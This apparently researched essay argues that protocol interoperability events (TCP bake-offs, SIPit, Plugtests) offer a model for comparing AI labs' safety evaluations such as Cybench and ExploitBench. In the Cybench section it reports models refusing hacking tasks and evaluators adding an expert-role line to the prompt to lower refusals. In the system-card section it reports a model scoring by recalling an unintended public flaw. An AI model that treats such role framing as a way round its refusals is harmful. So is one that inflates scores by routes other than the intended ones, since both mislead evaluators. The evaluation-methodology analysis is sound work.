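# Interoperability testing events as a model for checking AI safety claims across labs

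## The problem: one evaluation name, several ways of running it

At an interoperability event, held in person or online, companies that have built products to the same written standard connect those products to find out whether they work together. Engineers call the standard a specification and each company's working version of it an implementation. Two implementations can behave differently even when both teams have read the specification carefully, and the event is meant to find these differences while there is still time to fix them.

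AI companies have a similar arrangement, though a looser one. Before releasing a model, they run safety evaluations, which test whether the model can do something dangerous, such as breaking into computers, whether it behaves as its developer intends, and whether the protections around it hold. For many of these evaluations, a research group publishes a set of tasks under a name that the whole field uses, such as Cybench or ExploitBench. AI labs, government institutes and private testing firms then run the tasks with their own code and settings. The published tasks and instructions serve as a specification, and each organisation's code and settings serve as an implementation.

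One name can therefore cover several different procedures, and a reader who sees only the scores cannot tell which was used. In early 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, called for comments on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and said in the call that consistent practices for AI evaluation were "only beginning to emerge". One possible remedy is an event modelled on interoperability testing, in which several organisations would run the same evaluation on the same model, compare their results and investigate any differences. Whether this could work depends on how an evaluation produces its score.

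### From prompt to percentage

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, a free framework for writing evaluations, divides each one into a dataset of prompts and target answers, a "solver" that gets an answer from the model, and a scorer that marks the answer. These parts can be seen in *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), a set of 40 tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants break into deliberately vulnerable systems to retrieve a secret string, the flag. Anthropic's best models now solve every Cybench task that the company runs, so the evaluation no longer tells strong models apart, but it is unusually well documented.

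One of the tasks, MOTP (for "multiple one-time password"), is a website with a login page and two flaws. One file exposes the username and password, both "admin". Another checks the one-time codes so loosely that it can accept a true/false value as a correct code. The prompt lists the files and gives the goal as capturing the flag on a server named otp:80. The model can read its own copy of the site's code, which contains a dummy flag, but the real flag is on the server.

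Each team has to choose how to word the prompt. In early trials, some models refused on ethical grounds, so Zhang and colleagues added a line telling the model that it was a cybersecurity expert doing a challenge to assess vulnerabilities. Another team might word this line differently, or obtain a version of the model without refusal training, and get more or fewer refusals.

A language model produces only text, so to attack a server it needs a harness, the software that provides its prompts, tools, memory, retries and limits during a test. The Cybench harness passes the prompt to the model, picks a command out of the reply, executes it on a Linux machine, adds the output to the model's memory and asks for the next command. In a successful run on MOTP, the model would read the files, log in with the leaked password, send the malformed code and collect the flag. Zhang and colleagues let the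 model see the original prompt and its last three exchanges, and had it write down a reflection, a plan and a thought before each command. The task doesn't require this setup. Another team could keep the whole history or add web search, and Zhang and colleagues tried four variants. The choice of harness matters most on long tasks, where one that preserves the state of the work and retries failed actions may let a model finish a job that it never finishes in a simpler one, as OpenAI observed in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

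The limits on each run also differ. In the main Cybench experiment, a model had 15 steps and one attempt per task, with at most 6,000 tokens (word fragments) of input and 2,000 of output. One model often returned nothing under the output limit, so the team raised that limit to 32,768 for that model alone. An older version of Inspect Evals' *Cybench*, a public reimplementation for the Inspect framework, allowed three wrong submissions and 30 messages.

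Evaluators can even disagree about which unit to limit. Lee and Brumley (2026) cap the number of turns in *ExploitBench*, which tests how far a model gets in turning a known browser flaw into a working attack. They argue that a cost limit penalises models whose makers charge more per token, and a time limit penalises models whose servers are slow that day. Some limits are accidental. In May 2026 the maintainers of Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, another reimplemented hacking test, found that their code had been treating the limit on turns as a limit on submissions.

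Each team also decides for itself how much elicitation to do, meaning how far to adjust prompts, tools and budgets to draw out a model's best performance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from a network of government AI institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises testers to tune their settings on one part of the tasks, typically 70 to 80%, and report results only from the rest. This is sound practice because it avoids fitting the settings to the scored questions. On a 40-task evaluation, however, it would leave 8 to 12 tasks for the reported score, so a team that follows the advice and a team that runs all 40 would report scores on different sets of tasks. The model itself can also vary, because testers choose how much reasoning effort to allow, and different hosting companies may serve the same model with materially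 different capabilities.

When the run ends, the scorer turns it into a result. For MOTP the scorer is a short program that looks for the flag and gives 1 or 0, but even this leaves a little room for interpretation. Zhang and colleagues give credit if the flag appears in the output of a command, even if the model never submits it. An implementation that required submission would fail a model that found the flag on its last step. They also offer a version with hints, which splits the task into five questions. In their sample run, GPT-4o answered four of the five, including the last, which asks for the flag. That run scores 1 on one of the paper's metrics and 0.8 on another. Evaluations without a flag to find, such as open-ended questions about laboratory work, need a person or a second model to judge the answers, and these judges differ more than string-matching programs do.

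Finally, the reported percentage depends on how attempts are counted. Suppose a model solves a task in one attempt out of five on average. Averaging over attempts gives it 20%. Counting the task as solved if any attempt succeeds gives 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance of success per attempt and k is the number of independent attempts. That is about 49% with three attempts and 67% with five. In one paper, Zhang and colleagues used a single attempt to compare models and the best of three to compare harnesses.

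The list of tasks varies as well. Anthropic used 35 of the 40 in the report accompanying Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, citing infrastructure constraints. The current Inspect Evals version of *Cybench* has 39, because the maintainers removed MOTP, the paper's worked example, in March 2026 over a licensing concern.

### What the scores are for

When a lab releases a new model, it usually publishes its evaluation results in a long report called a system card. The scores help support safety claims, which are statements that a model lacks a dangerous capability, behaves safely or has adequate safeguards. These claims matter because the labs' own policies tie precautions to levels of capability. Under OpenAI's policy, a model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-6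 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company judged its new model to have reached that level, based on public evaluations, internal evaluations and experts' tests, and strengthened its safeguards to match. Two days earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards) had placed the model in the lower of the company's two tiers of cyber risk.

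Scores are only part of the support for the labs' claims. Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 falls short of its threshold for dramatically speeding up AI research rested mainly on its staff's daily experience with the model. Both labs also use outside testers. The security firm Irregular and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio tested Astra. METR, an independent evaluator, examined how well Mythos 5.1 does AI research, but noted that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible.

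The two September cards both include ExploitBench, with the same 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Both also include ExploitGym, a larger test of the same kind, with the same 869 tasks. A regulator or journalist would naturally put the results in one table, as labs do themselves. Anthropic stated that its figures for other developers' models generally come from those developers' published results or from public leaderboards.

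The test settings differ, though. ExploitBench awards up to 16 flags per vulnerability, for stages that run from reaching the faulty code to taking full control of the program. OpenAI pooled the flags from five attempts and gave full marks if any attempt reached the highest stage. Anthropic also ran five attempts, but computed its percentage from three of them, chosen at random. On ExploitGym, OpenAI capped the number of tokens and set no time limit, while Anthropic allowed two hours in one series of runs and six in another. ExploitGym also needs a judge to decide whether an attack used the intended flaw, and in Anthropic's runs the judge was the same model that was being tested.

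Both labs disclosed these settings, and Anthropic warned that its ExploitBench results may not be directly comparable with leaderboard entries. Most published scores come with less detail. In *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a catalogue built from 101,955 reported results, 96.5% of entries lack at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Two labs may have good reasons to run the same evaluation with different settings, because the right settings depend on the claim being tested. OpenAI distinguishes a claim about what a model can do at its best, which requires the strongest credible harness for that model, from a claim that one model outperforms another, which requires fixed tasks, scoring and budget. A third kind of claim, that safeguards hold, requires the strongest credible attack. The worrying case is divergence, where two organisations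 run the same named evaluation on the same model, their results differ by more than chance explains, and neither can say why.

A test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and two labs can run identical code and both get invalid results. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that the figure was inflated. On one task, the model failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different, publicly known flaw from a later year and used it to take control of the program. The scorer worked as designed, but the result partly reflected the model's memory.

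A valid score isn't enough to show that a safety claim is true, because it covers only part of the claim. Whether safeguards are adequate depends on how persistent attackers are and how quickly the lab notices them, which exploit-writing scores don't measure.

An interoperability event helps check whether two labs ran the same test. It can help establish whether a safety claim is true only indirectly, by making one piece of the evidence more trustworthy.

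### The argument

The case for holding such events on safety evaluations can be set out as five premises and a conclusion.

1. Independent implementations of a shared specification diverge.
2. Each implementer has trouble seeing this alone.
3. Running the implementations together on common material exposes the divergence.
4. Named safety evaluations resemble such specifications in the relevant respects.
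5. It is possible to bring competitors to take part and to correct what the event finds.

Conclusion: events of this kind would make safety claims easier to check.

"Easier to check" means only that an outsider who sees two different scores could tell whether the models differ or just the methods. Premises 1 to 3 are about engineering in general and can be tested against the history of technical standards. Premise 4 supplies the analogy to AI, without which that history is irrelevant. Premise 5 is about incentives. Government institutes have already run a few joint tests of AI models, but companies that compete for customers have more to lose from a bad result, and even an event that would expose every divergence is useless if they don't attend.

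## Interoperability events: how they work and what they found

The first three premises come from network engineering. A network protocol is a set of rules for exchanging data between computers. Engineers who write protocol software have held interoperability events since the late 1970s. Their experience provides evidence about how often independent implementations diverge, whether one team can notice the divergence alone, and whether a joint test reveals it.

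### The TCP/IP bake-offs

TCP and IP are the protocols underneath most internet traffic. IP carries packets of data between networks, and TCP turns those packets into a reliable connection. In the late 1970s few teams had working implementations, and the specifications were still changing. Postel (1987) recalled in *TCP and IP Bake Off* that a team could check its implementation only by testing it against the others and arguing that the results proved it correct. These arguments were as likely to change the specification as the code. Jon Postel, a researcher at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, organised joint testing sessions, which the engineers called bake-offs.

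Four teams tried connecting their programs in December 1978, and six came to the institute on the weekend of 27–28 January 1979. According to the Computer History Wiki's *TCP and IP bake offs*, the six programs came from SRI, UCLA, MIT and the engineering firm BBN, and ran on machines ranging from a small LSI-11 to an IBM mainframe. BBN supplied three of the programs, including a port of SRI's, so the six were not fully independent.

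The engineers spread out in offices along a corridor, logged in to their own computers over the Arpanet, the internet's predecessor, and shouted to one another. Jack Haverty, a participant, wrote in *early networking* (2024) that at first each program could communicate with itself but not with any other. The problem was the checksum, a number that the sender computes from a packet's contents and the receiver recomputes to detect damage. Haverty's earlier account, *TCP/IP Meeting dates* (2006), explains that the teams disagreed about which fields went into the sum and in what order the bytes came, so each program rejected every packet from the others as damaged. The teams switched off their checksum tests, got the basic exchanges working, corrected the checksum code until their results matched, and switched the tests back on.

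No team could have found this fault by testing its program only against itself. A program that computes the checksum incorrectly when sending makes the same mistake when receiving, so the checksums match.

Most of that day's problems came from ambiguities in the specification, and Postel then changed it to describe what the six programs now did, according to Haverty (2014) in *internet-history Digest, Vol 84, Issue 4*. For the checksum, he first had to work out what calculation the teams had ended up with. Haverty (2014) recalled in *notable "bakeoffs"* that Postel used the bake-off results in writing RFC 761 and RFC 793, which defined TCP for the following decades. These are one man's memories, 27 to 45 years after the event, and they differ on whether the debugging took one day or two. His 2006 and 2024 accounts do agree on the checksum failure and how the teams fixed it.

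Postel's 1985 message *TCP Testing* records the rules of the next bake-off, held in April 1980. A team earned up to 10 points if its program could talk to itself, which meant opening a connection, sending data, closing without a crash, repeating all this without a restart, and getting through a testing gateway. Doing the same with another team's program earned up to 20 points for each partner, so a team in a field of six could earn up to 100 points this way.

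Harder tests were worth 10 points each. One was to survive a "Kamikaze" packet, which switched on as many features as possible at once. Crashing an opponent earned 30 points if the packets obeyed the specification and 20 if they didn't, so every team had a reason to look for faults in the others' work. The best excuse earned 10 points, and the fewest excuses earned 20. Postel also described a "flakeway", a gateway that would drop, corrupt or reorder an adjustable percentage of packets, so that teams could see how their programs performed on a bad network.

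A team that disabled its checksum test earned no points. At the 1979 event, Bill Plummer of BBN had asked Dave Clark of MIT to turn off his checksum test for a minute, then sent a packet that crashed Clark's machine and claimed the points.

The 1980 event took place over the network. Teams had from 8 to 27 April to run the tests, and sent in their own results by the following night. "You are on the honor system," Postel told them. In *Internet Meeting Notes* (1980), written that May, he recorded the view that the bake-off had done some good but had been "too distributed in space and time" to be as effective as one would like. The advice for the next one was to hold it on a single day, with participants in two or three places.

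### How an event runs

Later events kept the bake-off's basic form and added procedure. The best-documented series is for SIP, the Session Initiation Protocol, which sets up internet phone and video calls. SIP developers first met at Columbia University in April 1999 and later named the series SIPit. Columbia's *SIP Interoperability Test Event FAQ* describes how the early meetings ran.

A team needed a working implementation to take part. Journalists, recruiters and sales and marketing staff could not attend, and teams could normally bring two people per product. The organisers expected teams to have tested basic call setup beforehand, though there was no entrance exam, because other participants disliked spending time on someone else's elementary bugs. Before the event, the hosts sorted the products by role, such as phone or proxy (a server that forwards call requests), and by level (basic,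 intermediate or advanced). They then assigned pairs, or let teams find partners with similar capabilities.

Each pair ran a set of scenarios and recorded the messages. Castori, Pleinevaux and colleagues (1995) describe the equipment for this in *Interoperability testing in an Implementation of ISO/OSI Protocols*, which covers tests of factory communication software. They used a protocol analyser, a device separate from both products that captures and decodes the traffic between them. They also traced messages between the internal layers of their own program to see where a message went wrong.

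When a scenario failed, the two teams looked through the messages together, often changed the code on the spot, and tried again. This is much quicker than the usual route, in which a vendor whose customer reports an incompatibility may spend weeks communicating through two companies' support departments. The storage industry association SNIA gives this delay as a reason for holding its own events. After the paired tests, larger groups tried more complicated scenarios with several products at once.

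The last step was to report to the standards body. At SIP events, participants held a general discussion to collect problems with the specification for the working group that maintained it. Reports can also help a standard advance, because the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's main protocols, requires evidence that independently written implementations work together before it promotes a standard to a higher status. *Successful NETCONF Interoperability Testing Announced at IETF 85* (Wijnen, 2013) describes a two-day event held partly to provide this evidence, with five servers and ten clients for NETCONF, a protocol for configuring network equipment. The NETCONF working group backed the request for promotion after hearing the results.

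### What the pattern of failures reveals

The results of an event fit in a test matrix, a grid with one cell for each pair of implementations. Six implementations, A to F, make 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs. Suppose all six pass their self-tests, and each pair then tries to exchange one kind of message. Different causes of failure produce different patterns of failed cells.

| Cause | Failing pairs | Where they fall |
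|---|---|---|
| C has a coding error | 5 of 15 | Every pair that includes C |
| A, B and C read a sentence one way; D, E and F read it another way | 9 of 15 | Every pair with one member from each group |
| C alone reads the sentence differently | 5 of 15 | Every pair that includes C |
| All six read it differently | 15 of 15 | Everywhere |
| All six make the same mistake | 0 of 15 | Nowhere |

Nine failures between two groups that each work well internally suggest that the standard contains an ambiguous sentence or leaves an option to each maker. Five failures that all involve C may mean that C is at fault, or that C alone read an ambiguous sentence differently, perhaps correctly. The matrix shows the engineers where to look, but they need the message logs and the specification to decide who should change.

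*What's 'interop testing' and why is it so tricky?* (2021), a post on the blog of the Asia-Pacific internet registry, APNIC, warns against settling a disagreement between programs by siding with the majority or with the first implementer, who is as likely as anyone to have misread the specification. A majority is even less reliable when its programs share copied code. If five of six programs descend from one original, their agreement counts as only one reading of the specification.

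Many protocols give the two products in a test different roles, such as client and server, and a product that works in one role can fail in the other. Each pair then needs two series of tests, so n products need n(n − 1) series, or 30 for six products. Castori and colleagues point out that 12 products would need 132. An event in October 2006 drew 90 SIP implementations, which would make 4,005 pairs even without separate roles, far too many to test in the event's five days.

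A pass can also be misleading. Castori and colleagues' program connected to one commercial product but failed to connect to another, which checked a parameter that the first did not. If they had tested with only the first product, they would have recorded a success and missed the problem.

### Coding errors, unclear text and incompatible choices

Castori and colleagues, at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, connected their own implementation, about 150,000 lines of code, to several commercial products. They found 23 problems and classified them.

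Fourteen were coding errors, where the standard was clear but the code didn't follow it. Typical mistakes were rejecting a message because it contained an optional field, or requiring a field that the standard made optional.

Five problems came from unclear text in the standard. For instance, when two programs connect, they negotiate which services they will use, but the standard did not make clear which of two lists the reply should contain. One product followed one interpretation for "services" and the other for "capabilities" in the same message.

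The other four came from incompatible choices, where both products followed the standard but still couldn't communicate. Most of these involved addresses, because some products supported only certain address formats. Castori and colleagues conclude that implementations can be 100% correct and still fail to work together.

Each kind of problem needs a different fix. The maker can correct a coding error at the event. Only the standards body can clarify an unclear sentence in the standard. When makers have made incompatible choices, they must agree on a narrower set of options than the standard allows.

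The proportions come from one laboratory and one family of protocols, and they depend on how mature the software was. In a similar campaign in 1990, Hewlett-Packard found 45 problems with eight products, many of them in how messages were encoded. By the time of the Lausanne tests, better tools had removed most such errors. Both campaigns found defects with every vendor. In both, a product's defect rate fell as it was tested with more partners, although tests with each new partner still revealed at least one problem.

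### What the SIP events found

SIP has a longer public record because the organisers published summaries without naming companies. Seventy-three implementations took part in SIPit 18 in April 2006, and they generally worked together very well. The SIP Forum's *Activity report* on the event also lists a good number of faults. Several products looked up a server's address correctly but ignored the port number supplied with it and always sent to port 5060. Others, some of them mature, treated "Digest" and "DIGEST" as different words. Teams also disagreed about whether to put square brackets around IPv6 addresses, the newer, longer kind of internet address. By the end of the week most products accepted both forms, though about half still sent addresses with brackets and half without.

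New features fared much worse. One, called GRUU, gives each device its own address, so that a call can reach a particular phone when someone has several. At SIPit 18, five implementations had it, and they worked together. Six months later, at SIPit 19, participants said 15 implementations supported some version of it, but none worked together until the teams changed their code, according to the SIP Forum's report on the event. By the end of the week, a few had some scenarios running. These figures come from what participants told the organisers. In a separate test of 75 products from 25 vendors, Opus One's *Advanced SIP interoperability is slow in the making* found that 18% of 1,113 trials failed outright once the testers moved on to business features such as call transfer.

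Premise 1 therefore holds best for new or rarely used parts of a specification. Most pairs of implementations work together on the older parts, which have been through years of events and commercial use.

*Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Torture Test Messages* (Sparks, Hawrylyshen and colleagues, 2006) collects awkward messages that SIPit participants developed and refined at the events, drawing on some of the difficulties they had there. One valid message contains the line "MaX-fOrWaRdS: 0068", because the protocol ignores capitalization in field names and allows leading zeros. Another asks for the operation "RE%47IST%45R". In a web address, %47 and %45 stand for G and E, so a carelessly written program would read this as REGISTER, a common SIP command. SIP doesn't allow such codes in that position, so the program should treat the operation as unknown.

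A third message leaves out the space between a caller's name and address. The specification's grammar forbade this, but Sparks and colleagues judged the grammar wrong and told implementers to accept the message. They called the collection "a seed for a test plan" and did not try to cover every case. Developers can run these messages on their own, so what one group learned at an event can help teams that never attended.

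One SIPit exposed a serious flaw in the protocol's design. A SIP proxy can "fork" a call, forwarding it to several addresses so that multiple phones ring at once. Sparks, Lawrence and colleagues (2008), in *Addressing an Amplification Vulnerability in Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Forking Proxies*, describe two proxies with two addresses each, where every address forwards to both addresses on the other proxy. One call request becomes two, then four, then eight. Each request has a limit on how many times proxies may forward it, but at the recommended limit of 70, a single call would still generate 2⁷¹ − 1 requests, or more than two billion trillion.

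Participants tried a version of this with several proxies and a limit of no more than 20. The proxies bombarded one another for several hours before the experiment ended, and a few that rebooted rejoined the attack. Left to finish, the experiment would have taken almost 10 days. Sparks and colleagues estimated that it would take three trillion years with a limit of 70.

This problem does not fit any of the three Lausanne categories, since the proxies could follow the standard and still flood the network. The revised standard requires any proxy that forks a call to check that the call isn't looping. In the two-proxy example, this check cuts the total to 14 requests. But an attacker with ten cooperating addresses could still trigger almost ten million, so the revised standard also limits how many branches of a call can be active at once.

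The repair took much longer than a fix to one company's code. A draft existed by October 2006, but none of the 22 proxies at SIPit 19 that month had implemented it. The final version appeared in December 2008.

### A public network and an automatic matrix

Dan Lynch, who founded the Interop trade shows, brought interoperability testing into public view. In September 1988 his show connected 51 exhibitors to one another and to the internet through a network that volunteers had built. David Strom's history of this "Shownet" in The Internet Protocol Journal (2024) includes participants' memories of several failures. In 1988 a faulty version of one TCP/IP command in the show's Cisco routers brought the network down. At one of the 1991 shows, a high-speed fibre network called FDDI "completely melted down". Restarting a router wasn't enough to fix it, because engineers also had to reset the router's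 FDDI interface separately.

Manufacturers sent new software during the show, and engineers installed it while visitors were using the network. These realistic conditions exposed bugs, but one manufacturer's bug could disconnect everybody. After 1991 the organisers kept untested equipment on a separate network.

Software can now do much of this work without a meeting. The engineers Marten Seemann and Jana Iyengar built the QUIC Interop Runner to test implementations of QUIC, a newer protocol that does a job similar to TCP's for much web traffic. The runner packages each implementation so that anyone can start it with the same commands. It connects every client to every server over a simulated network and publishes the full matrix of results on a website, along with the logs. Some tests deliberately lose or corrupt packets, much as the flakeway did. An implementation can signal that it doesn't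 support a test, so a missing feature doesn't count as a failure.

Automation removes the problem that weakened the 1980 bake-off, because teams no longer have to be available at the same time and nobody has to trust a participant's own report. When a client and server fail a test together, people still have to explain the failure and decide whether to change the client, the server or the specification.

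### Confidential events and public scores

Most events where competitors test their products together keep the results private. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, has run events called Plugtests since 1999 and holds about eight a year. A typical event lasts five days and is open to non-members. The products tested range from early prototypes to finished goods. ETSI's *Testing and interoperability* states that a non-disclosure agreement covers all testing activities, so a company that sees a competitor's product fail must keep that to itself. ETSI's technical committees still receive feedback on the standards.

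The SIP events also became stricter about confidentiality. The early ones had no written agreement and relied on trust, though the organisers asked participants not to reveal bugs and published no results that identified a company. By SIPit 24, participants had to agree not to disclose, comment on or characterise the results, according to the event's host, the Japanese internet registry JPNIC.

The argument for secrecy is that it encourages companies to attend and talk openly. SNIA, whose storage events also use a non-disclosure agreement, says the agreement encourages candid troubleshooting and protects vendors while they fix their bugs. According to the APNIC post, a company that risks public shaming will probably stay away. Confidentiality also makes it possible to collect useful statistics on faults that few companies would volunteer under their own names. At SIPit 19, participants reported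 that 15% of the phones and other endpoints broke when they received a signed or encrypted message in S/MIME, a common format.

Browser makers publish their test results. In Interop, a yearly project unrelated to the trade show of the same name, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla work with the software consultancies Bocoup and Igalia to choose web features that behave differently from one browser to another. A public dashboard shows the percentage of the agreed tests that each browser passes and the percentage that all of them pass. Because browsers don't connect to one another, each is run against the same tests, which makes the project closer to conformance testing than to a bake-off. Like a bake-off, it aims to make independent implementations of one specification behave alike.

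Public scoring suits browsers for two reasons. Anyone can download a browser and run the tests, so keeping the scores secret would hide little. The participants also agree on the list of features before scoring starts, and a low score in January gives each company a target for the rest of the year. Neither reason applies to an unreleased prototype at a Plugtest.

Even a public event can lose its strongest participants. Cisco had once competed with IBM's proprietary networks, but by the late 1990s its main competitors were other makers of internet equipment. Larry Lang, who worked at Cisco, asked why the company should pay for a display that "suggested complete equivalence among all the products".

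A public dashboard lets outsiders see which browser fails a test, whereas a confidential event may improve every participating product while customers and regulators learn nothing about any particular one. Confidentiality persuades competitors to attend, but it also keeps outsiders from getting the information they need to check a claim.

### Passing an event and working in the field

Two products can pass every test at these events and still fail in use. The APNIC post gives two examples. Engineers had extensively tested BGP, the protocol networks use to exchange routing information, between vendors, but it still produced "ghost routes", paths that linger after the network that announced them has withdrawn them. Engineers had also tested TCP widely, but large numbers of connections could still slow down or retry at the same moment. Van Jacobson, a network researcher, later worked on randomising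 the timing to prevent this. Both problems arise among many machines over time, so a short test of two products will probably miss them.

The choice of tests leaves further gaps. Postel noted that the bake-off tests did not consider performance. Castori and colleagues sent only correct sequences of commands over an undisturbed network, so they never tested how their program recovered from lost data. They recommended also running conformance tests, because those can trigger mechanisms that ordinary use rarely does.

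The objection is correct, and experienced organisers accept it. In *notable "bakeoffs"* (2014), Dave Crocker, who wrote several internet standards, says only that an event cheaply makes sure the basic paths through the code work between products. He adds that conformance tests alone never assure this, because any two independent implementations can interact in unpredictable ways. Premise 3 should likewise claim only that running implementations together exposes the divergences that the chosen partners and scenarios happen to trigger.

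Organisers can widen that range. The SIP flood also involved many machines over time, and no pair of phones making an ordinary call would have revealed it. Participants exposed it by deliberately connecting several proxies in a loop and leaving them running for hours.

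## Conformance tests and certification laboratories

Certification is the usual way to give outsiders a test result they can use. The maker of a product pays an independent laboratory to test it against a written standard, fixes any faults in private, and receives a certificate that anyone can look up. Buyers don't see the failed tests, but they get a public verdict on a named product, which confidential events such as SIPit and the Plugtests never provide. Certification laboratories rely largely on conformance tests, which don't require another maker to take part.

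### A fixed test instead of a partner

In a conformance test, testers check a product against a fixed test suite or a reference implementation, a program they assume follows the standard perfectly. In the procedure Castori and colleagues describe, the reference implementation starts an exchange, and the testers record whether the product responds as the standard prescribes. An interoperability test replaces the reference implementation with another company's product, which may have its own faults.

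Cousin (2003), in *Interoperability Events Complementing Conformance Testing Activities*, warns that in practice passing a conformance test does not guarantee that two products interoperate, and that interoperating products may not conform to the standard. Products that passed a thorough test should also work together if the standard left nothing optional or unclear, but few standards meet that condition.

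When a standard has optional features, two products can easily both conform to it and still fail to work together. In the Lausanne tests, the Swiss academic network used an address format that the standard permitted but some commercial products did not support. A conformance suite that accepts any permitted format would pass both the network and those products, even though they could not connect.

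Unclear text in a standard has a similar effect. When a sentence has two readings, test writers have to pick one or leave the point untested. Leaving it untested lets products with either reading pass, while picking one makes the test suite another interpretation of the standard, possibly a wrong one.

Conversely, two products can work together while both break the standard if they make the same mistake. Several products at SIPit 18 ignored the port number they had looked up and always sent to port 5060. Two such phones, both listening on port 5060, could call each other without trouble. A conformance test that put its server on a different port would fail them both.

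*Pillar 2 Interoperability events*, from the United Nations' telecommunications agency (ITU), places interoperability tests in the development phase and conformance tests at market entry. Castori and colleagues found conformance tests most useful on early versions and much less necessary as the software matured. Both can be right, because a developer learns little from a test the product has passed many times, but a buyer who has never seen the product still wants the result.

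A conformance test for Cybench scorers could feed each one a recorded run in which the model found the flag but never submitted it, and check that the scorer returns 1, as the Cybench paper's rule requires. If two labs had both written scorers that required submission, their results would agree even though both scorers broke the published rule. Two labs with correct scorers could still report different scores because one allowed the model 15 steps and the other allowed 30.

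### From contract to certificate

The US and Canadian governments run a certification scheme for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and manages the keys. NIST set it up with Canada's Communications Security Establishment in July 1995. US federal agencies must use validated modules to protect sensitive but unclassified data, so makers need a certificate to sell to them for that purpose.

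The requirements are in the FIPS 140 standard, now in its third version. A companion document, the Derived Test Requirements, turns them into test methods. According to NIST's 2011 handout *ITL's Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*, the companion document is meant to make the tests repeatable and the results equivalent across laboratories.

A maker first signs a contract with a laboratory that a separate NIST programme has accredited. The laboratory tests the module, the maker fixes any faults found, and the laboratory sends a report to the two governments. NIST's *IUT List* names modules now under test, but NIST offers the list as a marketing service for vendors and has no detailed information about the modules at that stage.

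The report then joins a queue. NIST's *Modules In Process List* explains that the laboratory must pay a fee before review can start, and that NIST assigns reviewers as they become available. The reviewers can send questions to the laboratory or the maker, or put the submission on hold. If they are satisfied, they issue a numbered certificate and add the module to a public list. In late November 2026, NIST listed 771 active certificates. The newest, number 5605, was for a Google component.

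A buyer must check that the certificate covers the product being sold. A vendor may hold certificates only for individual encryption algorithms, which don't show that the module around them meets the standard. NIST advises buyers to ask for a signed letter giving the module's certificate number, then compare the vendor's details with the public entry for that certificate.

A module certified under the current standard stays on the active list for five years. A rule change can make its certificate lose value sooner, even if the product stays the same. NIST had approved the encryption method DES since the scheme began, but in 2005 it told laboratories to stop accepting new DES implementations and published a plan for moving agencies to stronger methods. A rule change can also affect modules still awaiting validation. In one case, NIST required laboratories and vendors to update their submissions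 and validated only those that complied.

NIST keeps separate lists for historical and revoked certificates. Agencies may keep a module from the historical list in an existing system but should not buy it for a new one. NIST scheduled all certificates under the previous version of the standard to move to the historical list after 21 September 2026. A reader therefore needs a certificate's status as well as its number.

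### What the laboratories found

In October 2002 Annabelle Lee, who directed the scheme at NIST, told a conference that laboratories had found security flaws in 80 of the 164 modules submitted. The flaws were in physical security, random number generation or key management. Of 332 algorithm implementations, 88 had security flaws and about two-thirds had documentation errors. Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002) reported her figures.

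By 2011, 61% of modules had flaws, according to NIST's handout on the scheme, and 8% of algorithms did, according to a companion handout. In both cases the makers corrected the flaws during testing.

| | Modules with security flaws | Algorithm implementations with security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 49% (80 of 164) | 27% (88 of 332) |
| 2011 | 61% | 8% |

The rise from 49% to 61% doesn't show that modules got worse, because these are only two measurements, taken nine years apart, and the mix of makers and products may have changed in between. The gap between the columns makes sense because an encryption algorithm generally has one correct output for a given input and key, so its maker can check it in-house against known answers. A module also has to store keys safely and resist tampering, which are harder to check against a list of right answers.

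The figures support the premise that implementers struggle to find their own faults. These makers specialised in security and had paid for laboratory time, so they presumably thought their modules were nearly ready. However, some may have used the laboratory as a cheap last round of debugging, and neither set of figures shows how serious the flaws were.

NIST goes further in its handout, arguing that without the scheme the government would have had less than a 50% chance of buying correctly implemented cryptography. This assumes that makers would have sold the modules just as they had submitted them.

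### Certified health records

A certification laboratory's fault count covers only the faults its tests look for. Finding the faults they miss requires examining certified products by other means. *Are Meaningful Use Stage 2 certified EHRs ready for interoperability?* (D'Amore, Mandel and colleagues, 2014) did this for electronic health records.

The US government had paid hospitals and doctors $21 billion to install and use certified record systems. To be certified under rules that took effect in 2014, a system had to produce patient summaries in a format called C-CDA, so that another clinic's software could read them. Certifiers checked these summaries with a NIST validator, which mainly tested whether each document had the right structure.

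D'Amore and colleagues contacted 107 organisations and collected 91 sample documents from 21 applications, 17 of which were certified by the end of the study. The documents described fictional patients, and the team chose one per application, usually the largest. Two team members inspected seven kinds of information in each chosen document, including allergies, medications and test results. They recorded recurring problems only once per section.

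They recorded 615 errors and variations. Errors broke mandatory rules of the format, while variations were allowed but could still confuse the receiving software. The largest group, 161, concerned optional elements that some systems included and others left out. Another 142 involved wrong or missing medical codes. In one document, an entry had the code for penicillin next to the text "codeine". In another, the dose was entered as "40 mg", but the drug's code required a number of tablets, so the value should have been 1.

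Ten of the 21 documents passed the official validator without an error. The other 11 averaged 71 errors, with the highest counts among the uncertified products. The team also ran the documents through a scorecard that one member had written to check their meaning, such as whether the medical codes existed and the units were standard. Scores averaged 63%, ranged from 23% to 100%, and did not correlate with the validator results.

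That missing correlation is the most useful finding for anyone who designs a certification test. The validator worked well enough for its purpose, but a clean result did not show whether the medical content was right. Several vendors told the team that they had focused more on passing the validator than on what clinics needed. Almost all said that they had too few worked examples and that the official guidance was ambiguous.

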